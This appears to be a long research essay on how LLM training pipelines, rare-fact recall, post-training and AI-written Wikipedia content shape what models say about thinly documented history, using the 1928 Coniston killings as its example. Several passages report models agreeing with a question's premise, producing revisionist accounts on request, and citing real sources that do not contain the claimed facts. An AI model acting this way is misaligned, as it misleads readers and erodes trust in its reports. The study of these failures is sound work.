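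Another program then scores each page for quality, based on examples of good and bad text. The institute's good examples came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, much of it written by earlier models. Its bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. A page scores well if it reads like a helpful explanation. A transcript of someone remembering what their grandmother said about 1928 might not, though that is a guess. Earlier models' output can thus affect how human writing is ranked for the next corpus, even if none of that output is included in it.

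Finally, the software sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, so engineers could choose how much to draw from each of the 480 groups and repeat the best pages. Penedo and colleagues repeat pages partly according to how many copies of each they found earlier, which may restore some of the lead the dominant account lost in deduplication.

Other developers select more strictly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its developers scored every document on grammar, factual accuracy and several other qualities, and kept only those rated high overall. A grammar score could count against testimony in Aboriginal English. If the scoring program relies on what it has already learned to rate accuracy, it might give a low score to an account that contradicts an official inquiry.

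Most of what the filters remove is spam, boilerplate and copies, and Penedo and colleagues found that each step generally improved the small models they trained in nine languages. But they tested reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge, and a model could do well on all of these even if filtering had removed every page on the September patrol from its training data.

### How much of a corpus is Wikipedia

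Wikipedia avoids most of these filters because developers usually download it separately and add it to the mix. Dodge and colleagues put it at 3% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In the main mix for the more recent Olmo 3, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens, or 0.04%.

Developers can make up for a source's small share of the training mix by repeating the source. In this stage, the Allen Institute repeated its collection of mathematical web pages about four and a half times on average, but left out more than a third of the documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. That text dated from March 2023, so later improvements to an article had no effect. For the previous generation, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the smaller models went through the whole mix once and the largest went through it one and a half times.

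These figures understate Wikipedia's influence. The crawl also includes its pages, and it was among the 25 largest websites in C4. The institute prefers to save small, valuable sources for a later stage of training, where Wikipedia may have more influence. Its share can also be larger in other languages. The Somali Wikipedia's 9,021 articles made up about 0.4% of the raw text for *SomaliWeb v1* (2026).

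OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the recipes for their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell how often those models are trained on a given article.

Wikipedia is a small part of the corpus, but other sources tend to be thin in the same places. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took a large set of trivia questions and counted the documents relevant to each one in Wikipedia and four web-based corpora. They then compared how the corpora ranked the questions by these counts, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Wikipedia's scores against the others were between 0.87 and 0.91. Trivia is not contested history, but the result gives little reason to expect the rest of the web to fill an encyclopedia's gaps.

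### Rewording sources on purpose

Developers deliberately add some machine-written text to their training data. They have a model reword sources they trust, so that the next model is trained on the same facts in different words. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) cites the 2025 Chinese model Kimi K2 as an example, along with Nemotron-CC, a corpus whose developers turned good web pages into question-and-answer pairs and lists of facts.

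Gu and colleagues tried a version of it with Wikipedia. They collected biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each, and made them a tenth of the training text. They also condensed each biography into one line with the person's name, birth date and occupation. When they added enough of these lines to equal 30% of the biographies' text, each fact appeared roughly three times as often, and the model learned about 20 times as many facts. The model was small, with 410 million *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

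Scraping an unlabeled AI-written article is different. A developer who rewords Kimber's work can check the new version against the original, keep both, and decide which facts to repeat. If the developer instead scrapes an anonymous article on Coniston, there is no original to compare it with and no way to see that the September patrol is missing. The facts repeated in scraped articles also depend on what people asked a chatbot to write about.

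Rewording could therefore help a minority account if developers pick a source that contains it, but not if they reword everything equally, because the account would still make up the same share of the text. A one-line summary of Coniston would probably give the year, the place and the figure 31, so repeating it a thousand times would make the Board's count even more familiar without helping models learn the testimony.

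### What happens to facts that few documents mention

Even if a few pages about the September patrol reach the corpus, a model may not recall what they say. Kandpal and colleagues used models with public training data to test how the number of relevant documents affects recall. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence as relevant. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it had around 10,000.

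People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about obscure things, so those questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every document in C4 that was relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. It did much worse than the original on questions that had once had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents had made the difference. The deletion hardly mattered for questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, because the original model had already failed most of them.

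Even when ten documents count as relevant to a question, only a few may answer it. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 such documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to do so.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of invented people so they could control exactly how often each fact came up in training. They counted each appearance of a fact as an *exposure*, whatever the wording. Their models stored about two bits of information per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about one bit with 100.

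Mixing junk text into the training data reduced the learning of rare facts far more than that of common ones. With seven parts of junk to one part of biography, the models' capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20, while for facts with 1,000 exposures it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a label, much like a website's name, at the start of each useful passage cut the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, because the models learned which source was worth memorising. Labelling text from the Newcastle database in the same way might make its facts more likely to be learned.

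### Just above and just below a threshold

Gu and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model can miss a rare fact completely. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it does most to improve the prediction of text. Storing a fact is worthwhile only if the fact comes up often enough. Otherwise the model predicts better overall by using the same capacity for ordinary web text. The minimum frequency falls as models grow:

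minimum frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Here M is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly its errors on web text shrink as capacity increases. In experiments with invented biographies, the exponent α+1 was about 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times larger should retain facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Recall can drop very steeply at the threshold. In one experiment, a model with 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens of text, a fifth of it short invented biographies. With 720,000 people, each biography appeared about 89 times, and the model recalled 39.8% of the facts. With 800,000 people, each appeared about 80 times, and recall fell to 1.2%, not far above the 0.4% expected from guessing.

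If this training run had also included Kimber's estimate that at least 12 men died on the September patrol, and the model had learned it the way it learned facts in the biographies, 89 appearances would give the model a fair chance of recalling it. If a filter removed nine of those appearances, the model would have almost no chance of recalling it. The Board's figure of 31 might appear 5,000 times, and losing nine of those appearances, or even 900, would make no difference. By the formula, a model ten times larger would need only about six appearances of Kimber's estimate in the same amount of text.

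The comparison has to use the same amount of text because a fact's share of the text matters more than how many times it appears. When Gu and colleagues trained the small model four times as long on 1.28 million biographies, each one appeared about 200 times, but recall stayed near zero.

Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less obvious in real text, where some facts are harder to learn than others. Something similar does happen in real text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports attempts to extract email addresses from models whose training text included the emails of Enron, the failed energy company. The attempts recovered about one in 600 of the addresses that had appeared once and about one in four of those that had appeared at least 50 times. The rate barely changed up to 13 appearances and then climbed steeply. Historical claims differ from email addresses, which are exact strings,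 because a model can learn a claim from many different wordings.

Whether a model learns a fact depends on when the fact appears in training as well as how often. Models gradually forget, and *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) argues that they will not retain a fact if its appearances are too far apart. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets. No fixed number of web pages can therefore guarantee that a model retains a historical account.

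A model that has not retained a fact often generates text about it anyway. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* explains that training can reward a likely generic phrase over a correct but rare one. A model that had learned about police patrols in general, but not about Murray's, might write that he made some arrests and went home, which happens to be close to the official version.

### Whether larger models have solved the problem

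In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as it had, to match people on questions about rare facts. No model is near that size, but models have since learned many more rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives the example of a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o correctly said that the contest existed but made up the titles of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real ones.

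Li tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the second most obscure tier, and the best models scored 22% to 28% on the most obscure, partly through lucky guesses. A small model could not have matched either result, so people who use the largest models can now get correct answers about much more obscure facts than before.

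Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear improvement over time in recall of rare facts once size was taken into account. Smaller models have become much better at reasoning, but storing a specific date or name still takes up some of a model's capacity. Someone who uses a small, cheap model to write encyclopedia articles will probably get about as few rare facts as they would have from a model of that size three years ago.

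Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, compared topics instead of individual facts. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. They had no access to any model's corpus, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for its frequency in training. For 16 of the models, the results fitted this equation:

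recall score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. On this fit, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as increasing the literature on a topic more than a thousandfold. That favours minority accounts, because developers keep building larger models, while the testimony from 1928 will never grow that much.

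But a wide gap remains. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the study's largest model of publicly known size, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works on it, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. The September patrol surely has fewer than 32 works on it.

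Some of these failures are access loss, meaning the model has stored the fact but leaves it out of the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score in Li's test rose by 17 points when it could reason before answering. Reasoning gave no benefit on the most obscure tier, which suggests that the model had stored little of that material. A model can also leave out stored facts by declining to answer. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, and Li attributes this mainly to the later version declining more often. For the September patrol, "I don't know" would be better than an invented patrol report, though it would not tell the reader about Kimber.

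Training with less precise arithmetic can save developers money, but it may also slow the learning of rare facts. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found this effect in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer, such as a birthplace or the title of a paper, but "How many people died at Coniston?" has several competing answers. Li cites research on *knowledge overshadowing*, in which common knowledge suppresses less common related facts, as do Smith and colleagues. Overshadowing could therefore cause access loss even in a model that had learned Kimber's account well.

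## What language models write about contested and thinly documented history

An article on Coniston could misrepresent the September patrol through an *error*, such as a wrong date or an invented arrest, or through an *omission*, by leaving the patrol out. It could also change the *emphasis* without stating anything false, for example by giving the Board of Enquiry three paragraphs and Dick Kimber half a sentence. A fact-checker can catch an error by looking it up, but will notice the omission only if they already know about the patrol. Studies of model-written history often count such faults together, so their overall fault rates can mislead.

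### Errors, omissions and softened facts

Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, put 1,066 questions about monuments, artworks, customs and their preservation to five small open models. GPT-4o and a team of heritage professionals sorted the faults in the answers into eight types. More than 65% of the answers had at least one fault. One answer had the wrong end date for China's Western Zhou period. Another described an American museum's purchase of its Benin Bronzes but played down the fact that British forces had looted them. The purchase may well have happened, so the second fault is one of emphasis rather than factual accuracy.

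The 65% figure is a poor guide to today's chatbots. The models had only six to eight billion parameters and appear to be base versions, which have not been post-trained to answer questions. The researchers also limited answers to 70 words, which left little room for a second point of view. The most common fault was that answers were too general to address the question.

On folklore, customs and other intangible heritage, the team found no answers that presented a dominant narrative at the expense of others. Depending on the model, 25% to 35% of the answers had wrong details, and 9% to 41% were invented or admitted ignorance. On artefacts and buildings, 15% to 22% of the answers from four of the models played down or left out part of the history. Each subject had only 60 or 70 questions, but the pattern makes sense, because a model can't give a slanted account of history it has no information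 about.

Ortu and colleagues tested somewhat more capable models and found that they softened history more than they invented it. For each of 500 contested events, a model wrote requests for 11 kinds of text, such as a textbook passage, a museum label or a social media post. Five mid-sized models answered, and three models acted as judges, comparing each answer with a factual and a revisionist account. On neutral requests, the share of answers not judged closer to the factual account ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B.

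Between 0.8% and 4.2% of these non-factual answers endorsed the revisionist account outright. More than half of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers, or roughly 6% of all its answers, mentioned the event but softened or omitted its worst facts. Such an answer might describe a state-caused famine as "agricultural difficulties". Grok-3-mini was more likely to present the two accounts as equally valid.

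Format made a large difference. Social media posts, museum labels and commemorative speeches were among the worst, while textbook passages, fact checks and structured records were the best. An encyclopedia article is more like a textbook than a speech, so the overall rates probably overstate the problem for reference works.

No historians helped build the dataset. The judges gave identical scores on the four-point scale only 59% of the time, though their simpler verdict of whether a text was factual matched the majority of five human raters for 86% of a small sample. A more basic limit is that the factual account in each pair follows mainstream scholarship. If scholars have neglected a community's testimony, a model can leave it out too and still get full marks.

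### Where models know little

The simplest reason for a model to leave something out is that it has little information about it. In *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser et al. (2024) tested models on four-choice questions from a databank of world history. Scores ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 25% for guessing. The more advanced models did best on the Americas and worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

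Those models are now old, and the scores of newer ones depend heavily on the test. In *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while students averaged 44.1%. Six of the models scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history, but the gap was negligible for the top two.

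This is good evidence that strong models have learned the standard history of a mid-sized country, but weaker evidence that they know neglected accounts, because a state exam covers what schools teach. The exam papers and official answers are also online, so the models may have seen them in training.

Other recent tests still find gaps. *ListQA* (2026) measured how well models recall lists of facts from Wikipedia. Recall was poorer for Africa and Asia than for the Americas and Europe in every model family and at every size. North America supplied 78% of the dataset, though, so the results for other continents rest on far fewer questions. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on China's imperial examinations. The models were competitive at historical reasoning but fell far behind historians with reference books at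 explaining terms or stating precise facts. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), a review of five history benchmarks, reports that performance collapses as tests move from Western to global history and from multiple choice to open-ended answers, which are closer to writing an encyclopedia article.

Knowing the facts may not be enough to interpret sources well. One Polish exam question required the models to put historical sources in order. On every attempt, six of the eight models inferred the order from what the texts described, without considering who had written them and when. A model that read Constable Murray's patrol report this way would conclude that he took two prisoners and killed nobody. The result gives some experimental support to Jason Heppler's doubt that models can read sources against the grain, although GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the mistake.

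### Rare claims that models know but seldom write

Sharpening can keep a rare account out of an answer even when the model has learned it. One cause is top-p sampling, a common rule for selecting tokens. It keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, often 90%, and discards the rest. At a 90% cutoff, a model that gave the official toll of 31 a 95% probability would never write a higher figure.

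Measuring sharpening directly would mean comparing a model's answers with its training corpus, which is seldom possible for commercial models. *What and Whose Knowledge?* uses web search as a substitute. The researchers asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, to write about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and software grouped claims with the same meaning. The researchers then calculated a measure of variety that ecologists use for counting species:

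diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If answers about a massacre divide evenly between two death tolls, the diversity is 2. If 95% give one figure and 5% the other, it is 1.22, although both figures still appear. The measure therefore falls as an account becomes rarer, well before the account disappears.

The diversity of claims in model output has risen over the past three years in every model family except Qwen, which is evidence against steady narrowing. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at an average of 2,621. But the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, so a person who read those pages would have found a wider range of claims than one who asked GPT-5 in many different ways. Part of this gap may come from the experiment, because the researchers used top-p sampling at 90%, which excludes the least likely words.

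Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones, even though they have been found to recall many more rare facts. A model can know more and still give the same few claims whenever someone asks a general question, which would be access loss. Some of the smaller models' variety may also be error, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones and smaller models make more mistakes.

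The researchers also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries, the claims reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and the reverse was true for none. This is less surprising given that the requests were in English. Every topic also had a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, so the study cannot show what happens to an event as obscure as the September patrol.

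Choosing tokens more randomly is not an easy fix. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites evidence that it adds more incoherence than novelty. Rios-Sialer also had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. The nurse was female by default, and even when the opening words referred to a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse a woman. Although these stories are fiction rather than history, they show how strongly a model can return to the usual version.

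### How post-training favours the standard answer

In post-training, developers often have people or other models rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. A clear, confident answer may well score better than one that explains why two communities disagree. If so, the model would become less likely to include the less familiar account, even though nobody had objected to it.

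To isolate this effect, *Narrowing the Horizon* compares base models with post-trained versions of the same models. The researchers used eight open families and asked each model 64 versions of a question about the best way to tackle climate change, 50 times per version. They counted how often the answers mentioned each of 48 topics. Post-trained models wrote much more about renewable energy and much less about nuclear power, alternative economic systems and social or political change.

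The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in the smaller base models. An increase of that size in the odds would raise a topic from 10% of answers to about 83%. In a second experiment, on poverty and homelessness, there were nearly as large shifts in the other direction. The odds of mentioning reform of landlords' practices fell by a factor of about 22, enough to take a topic from 20% of answers to about 1%.

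Neither experiment concerned history, and many of the prompts asked for a single sentence about the "best" solution, which forces a choice, whereas a full article has room for more than one. Later models can also bring back a topic that earlier ones left out, as recent commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open post-trained models did. A model that specialists had trained on climate questions stayed closest to the variety of the base models.

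A researcher could run the same comparison for Coniston by asking a base model and its post-trained version about the killings 50 times each and counting the answers that mention Aboriginal testimony. If the testimony appeared only in the base model's answers, post-training would be responsible for the omission, but if both models left it out, something else would be. Nobody has published such a test on a minority historical account.

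Post-training may also make models too ready to agree with whoever is asking. Some essay topics in the Polish exam called for an argument against the stated thesis. Trzoss and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 argued against it in only a third of its attempts, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 77.8%. Under the official marking scheme, essays with the wrong stance averaged 14.68 points out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for those with the right one. A fluent article that accepts the premise of a question could get past a human editor just as easily. A model asked to explain how Murray's men defended themselves at Coniston may do so without mentioning that anyone disputes the claim of self-defence.

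### One invention, asked about in different ways

Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russia honours Alexander Popov with an annual Radio Day. In June 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked eleven widely used language models about this and 20 similar disputes in twelve languages (*Same question, different history*, 2026). They sent each of 1,380 fixed questions to every model five times. Another model then recorded the inventors named in each of the roughly 75,900 answers.

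Marconi appeared in at least 98% of the answers about radio, whatever the language. Popov appeared in 85% of the answers to questions in Russian and 48% of the answers in other languages. Other claimants showed a similar but smaller difference:

| Claimant | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
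| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| The Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?") and others named two claimants. Across all the disputes, claimants named in the question appeared in 84% to 91% of answers. Naming Popov in an English question may therefore raise his chance of being mentioned about as much as asking in Russian does, but the person asking has to have heard of him.

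Nearly all the answers about radio acknowledged some dispute or rival, and only 0.8% presented a single inventor as settled fact. Yet about half of the answers in languages other than Russian left Popov out. An article can therefore look balanced and still omit a particular account. If an article on Coniston mentions "differing estimates of the death toll", a reader might reasonably assume that it has covered the disagreement, and never learn of the September patrol.

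Answers gave only one name more often when one English-speaking claimant dominated. For insulin, where Frederick Banting is much better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, 23.6% of answers gave only one name.

Guey and colleagues did not check the first model's coding against human readers, although a second model agreed with it on 98.4% of decisions about who was named. The models almost always replied in the language of the question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked in Russian from the effect of answering in Russian. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language did not explain the difference, so the most likely cause is the wider body of text in that language. If that is right, a speaker of Warlpiri can expect little benefit from asking in Warlpiri, because models have so little Warlpiri text to learn from.

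The language of a question can also change a model's verdict. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, had 13 models judge 14 disputed statements in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. On the statement that Transylvania had a mainly Romanian population in 1918, answers in Hungarian differed sharply from the consensus of the other languages. But the models had to reply "yes" or "no" even when they lacked information, and over four identical runs, 19% to 25% of the questions drew both answers from the same model in the same language. A difference between single answers in two languages is therefore weak evidence that the language caused it.

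### Asking for a community's viewpoint

The radio questions included a person's name but no request for the Russian view. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested such requests on 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. They gave four models a neutral description of each event and two national interpretations, then asked which interpretation was correct. The models could also answer that both were equally correct or that both were wrong.

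On the events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American interpretation 81% of the time and the Chinese one 19%. Asking it to be unbiased changed almost nothing. When the researchers told the model it was a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese interpretation 95% of the time. The other three models also switched almost completely, including two that had often called the interpretations equally correct.

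So naming a viewpoint can override a model's default, while a general appeal for fairness may not. But the prompt already contained both interpretations, so the models only had to choose one. A request for the Warlpiri view of Coniston requires the model to recall that view. The model may repeat the testimony if it has learned it, but otherwise it may invent something that sounds suitable.

Language models also readily adopt unsound viewpoints when asked. When Ortu and colleagues explicitly requested revisionist accounts, between 80.7% and 96.9% of the answers were non-factual. Because models comply with such requests, they could help one reader find Aboriginal testimony but will also help another deny a famine.

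### Giving the model the sources

Retrieval avoids some of these problems. Software searches for relevant pages and adds passages from them to the prompt, so the model can use an account it never learned. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, retrieval raised the average diversity score from about 940 to about 1,600. Topics about the United States gained more than those about many other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the US. Retrieval also helped more when the search results for a country's topics were more varied.

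Even with both accounts in the prompt, a model may keep only one. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, tested this with the Night Attack of 1462, in which Vlad the Impaler fought the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. They extracted conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles and gave them to a model with four different instructions. Another model scored the summaries from 0 to 1 for neutrality and for how well they preserved the disagreement:

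| Instruction | Neutrality | Disagreement preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| State what each source claims and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model tried to settle the dispute and often adopted one side's version, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. The last instruction closely resembles the scoring criteria, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The result for the historian's instruction is more persuasive because that instruction did not mention disagreement. The experiment covered only one event.

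Retrieval can also return only one side of a dispute. Creanga and colleagues examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Wallachia and Hungary. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition. The researchers classed 91% of the Romanian article's citations as supporting the Romanian account, and found the Hungarian article's citations fairly balanced. A model that retrieved only the Romanian article would get little sign of a dispute.

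Someone who generates encyclopedia articles in bulk can instruct the model to attribute conflicting claims, using the same wording for every article. Requesting a particular community's view is less practical, because the operator would have to know in advance that the Warlpiri, or Kimber, have something to add. But the model can describe the conflict only if the search finds both Kimber's reconstruction and the Board's report.

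## How much machine-written text is in encyclopedias and on the web

If a model leaves the September patrol out of an answer, the omission misleads only the person who asked, unless somebody publishes the answer and it reaches other readers and perhaps later models. Nobody keeps a register of machine-written pages, so researchers use *detectors*, programs that classify text as human- or machine-written from its wording, to estimate how many there are.

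### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Pangram, a commercial detector with a free version called Open Pangram, was trained on texts known to be human- or machine-written. Binoculars, another detector, needs no such examples and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both sometimes flag a human-written text, which is a *false positive*, and miss some machine-written texts. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of machine-written texts it catches.

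Suppose that 300 of 1,000 English web pages are machine-written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put Open Pangram's false positive rate on English pages at 4.5% and its sensitivity to fully machine-written English at about 72.5%. At those rates it would flag about 217 of the machine-written pages and 32 of the 700 human ones, or 249 in all. A researcher who simply counted flags would report 25%. The correction is:

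true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here the correction gives (0.249 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.30. It can also lower an estimate. If the detector flagged only 5% of the pages, the true share would be under 1%, because nearly all the flags would be mistakes.

Researchers can measure false positives by running a detector on pages from before ChatGPT, when people wrote almost all text. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on archived pages from 2019 to 2021. They had set it to flag 1% of the human writing in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. These flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A newer paid version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, so Open Pangram's flags were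 almost certainly errors, not early machine text. The US-based Pew Research Center also found that a paid version of Pangram flagged very little in pages from before ChatGPT.

The 28.5% matters for bilingual community sites. Without a correction, a site that prints testimony in Warlpiri and English could look heavily machine-written even if people wrote all of it.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent web pages are machine-written. Researchers have to rely on test collections, many of which contain text from old models. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of the machine-written texts in the one collection available, and more than half of the non-English web pages in the study were in languages that no test covered. If newer models are harder to detect, a fall in sensitivity will look like a fall in machine writing.

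The correction works for large groups of pages but cannot show who wrote a particular page. Visokay and colleagues report that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the study appeared.

### New articles on Wikipedia

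Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate of how much of Wikipedia is machine-written in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They set two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles and a smaller share of German, French and Italian ones. Subtracting the 1% expected to be flagged by mistake leaves about 4% for English, but the detectors also missed some machine-written articles, so Brooks and colleagues present their results as lower bounds.

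The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their own subject or took one side on a controversial topic. A one-sided article about Coniston might argue for or against the Board of Enquiry's finding, depending on what its author had asked for.

Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, later checked its own participants' work. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%) of the 3,078 new articles participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged none from before ChatGPT, and the share then rose every term, so the average understates the rate at the end of the period.

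About half of the organisation's staff spent a month reading the 178 articles. They found invented sources, the problem they had expected, in only 7%. In more than two-thirds, a sentence cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

This fault could harm a minority account more than an invented source would. A model might write that Constable Murray's September patrol was peaceful and cite Dick Kimber, the historian who reconstructed the killings. Readers who did not check the citation would think Kimber had endorsed the official version.

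Wiki Education's 5.8% is close to Brooks and colleagues' figure, but the two are not directly comparable because Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero and Binoculars on new articles in general, while Wiki Education ran Pangram on its own participants' articles.

Early warnings may reduce the problem. In the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education began scanning participants' edits almost as they made them and sending an automatic email when Pangram flagged one. Staff had expected from the earlier trend that about 25% of participants would add generated text to live articles, but 5% did. A projected trend is a weak basis for comparison, though, and these editors had training and supervision that most newcomers lack. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the scans continued in the first half of 2026 and that staff treat a flag as a reason to check the text, not as proof that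 a model wrote it.

### The standing encyclopedia

These figures describe new articles, not Wikipedia as a whole. Suppose an encyclopedia of seven million articles gains 200,000 in a year and models write 5% of the new ones. It would then have 10,000 machine-written articles out of 7.2 million, or about 0.14%. Most of English Wikipedia dates from before ChatGPT, so the machine-written share of its text as a whole must be far smaller than the share in its newest articles.

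The calculation leaves out machine-written additions to older articles. Wiki Education found such additions by accident when Pangram flagged some participants' practice pages. The participants had copied a section from an existing Wikipedia article to work on, and that section was already machine-written. No one has a good estimate of how common such sections are. The article on Coniston could gain one without appearing in any count of new articles.

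For subjects that Wikipedia does not yet cover, the share of machine-written text among new articles matters more than the share across Wikipedia as a whole. If somebody writes a separate article on the September patrol next year, it will be one of these new articles, among which machine writing is much more common. Machine-written text is therefore concentrated where editors fill gaps in coverage.

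### Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text

In 2023, Wikipedia's editors considered a ban on AI "too harsh" because the tools helped people work faster, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. They later adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete certain AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

 

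In March 2026, Wikipedia editors voted 44 to 2 for a guideline against using language models to write or rewrite the substance of articles. Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026) explains that editors may still have a model copyedit their text if they review the changes and the model adds no new content. The guideline also lets editors use models to translate articles from other languages, but 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* found errors in translations by contractors who had pasted articles into chatbots.

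The copyediting exception could help someone whose written English is weak. For example, a Warlpiri speaker could summarise Kimber's reconstruction and have a model correct the grammar. Asking the model to write the summary would break the guideline, even if every sentence were accurate.

IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban's aim as a "purely human-written corpus". If the editors succeed, AI developers will keep a large source of text that no earlier model has filtered, though it will still have the gaps that human editors leave.

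### How volunteers find violations

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors, began in 2023. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* reports that its founders had noticed odd prose in articles and reproduced the style with ChatGPT, which gave them a list of catchphrases to search for. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview published on 21 October 2026 that volunteers now also examine editing histories and check whether sources support the text.

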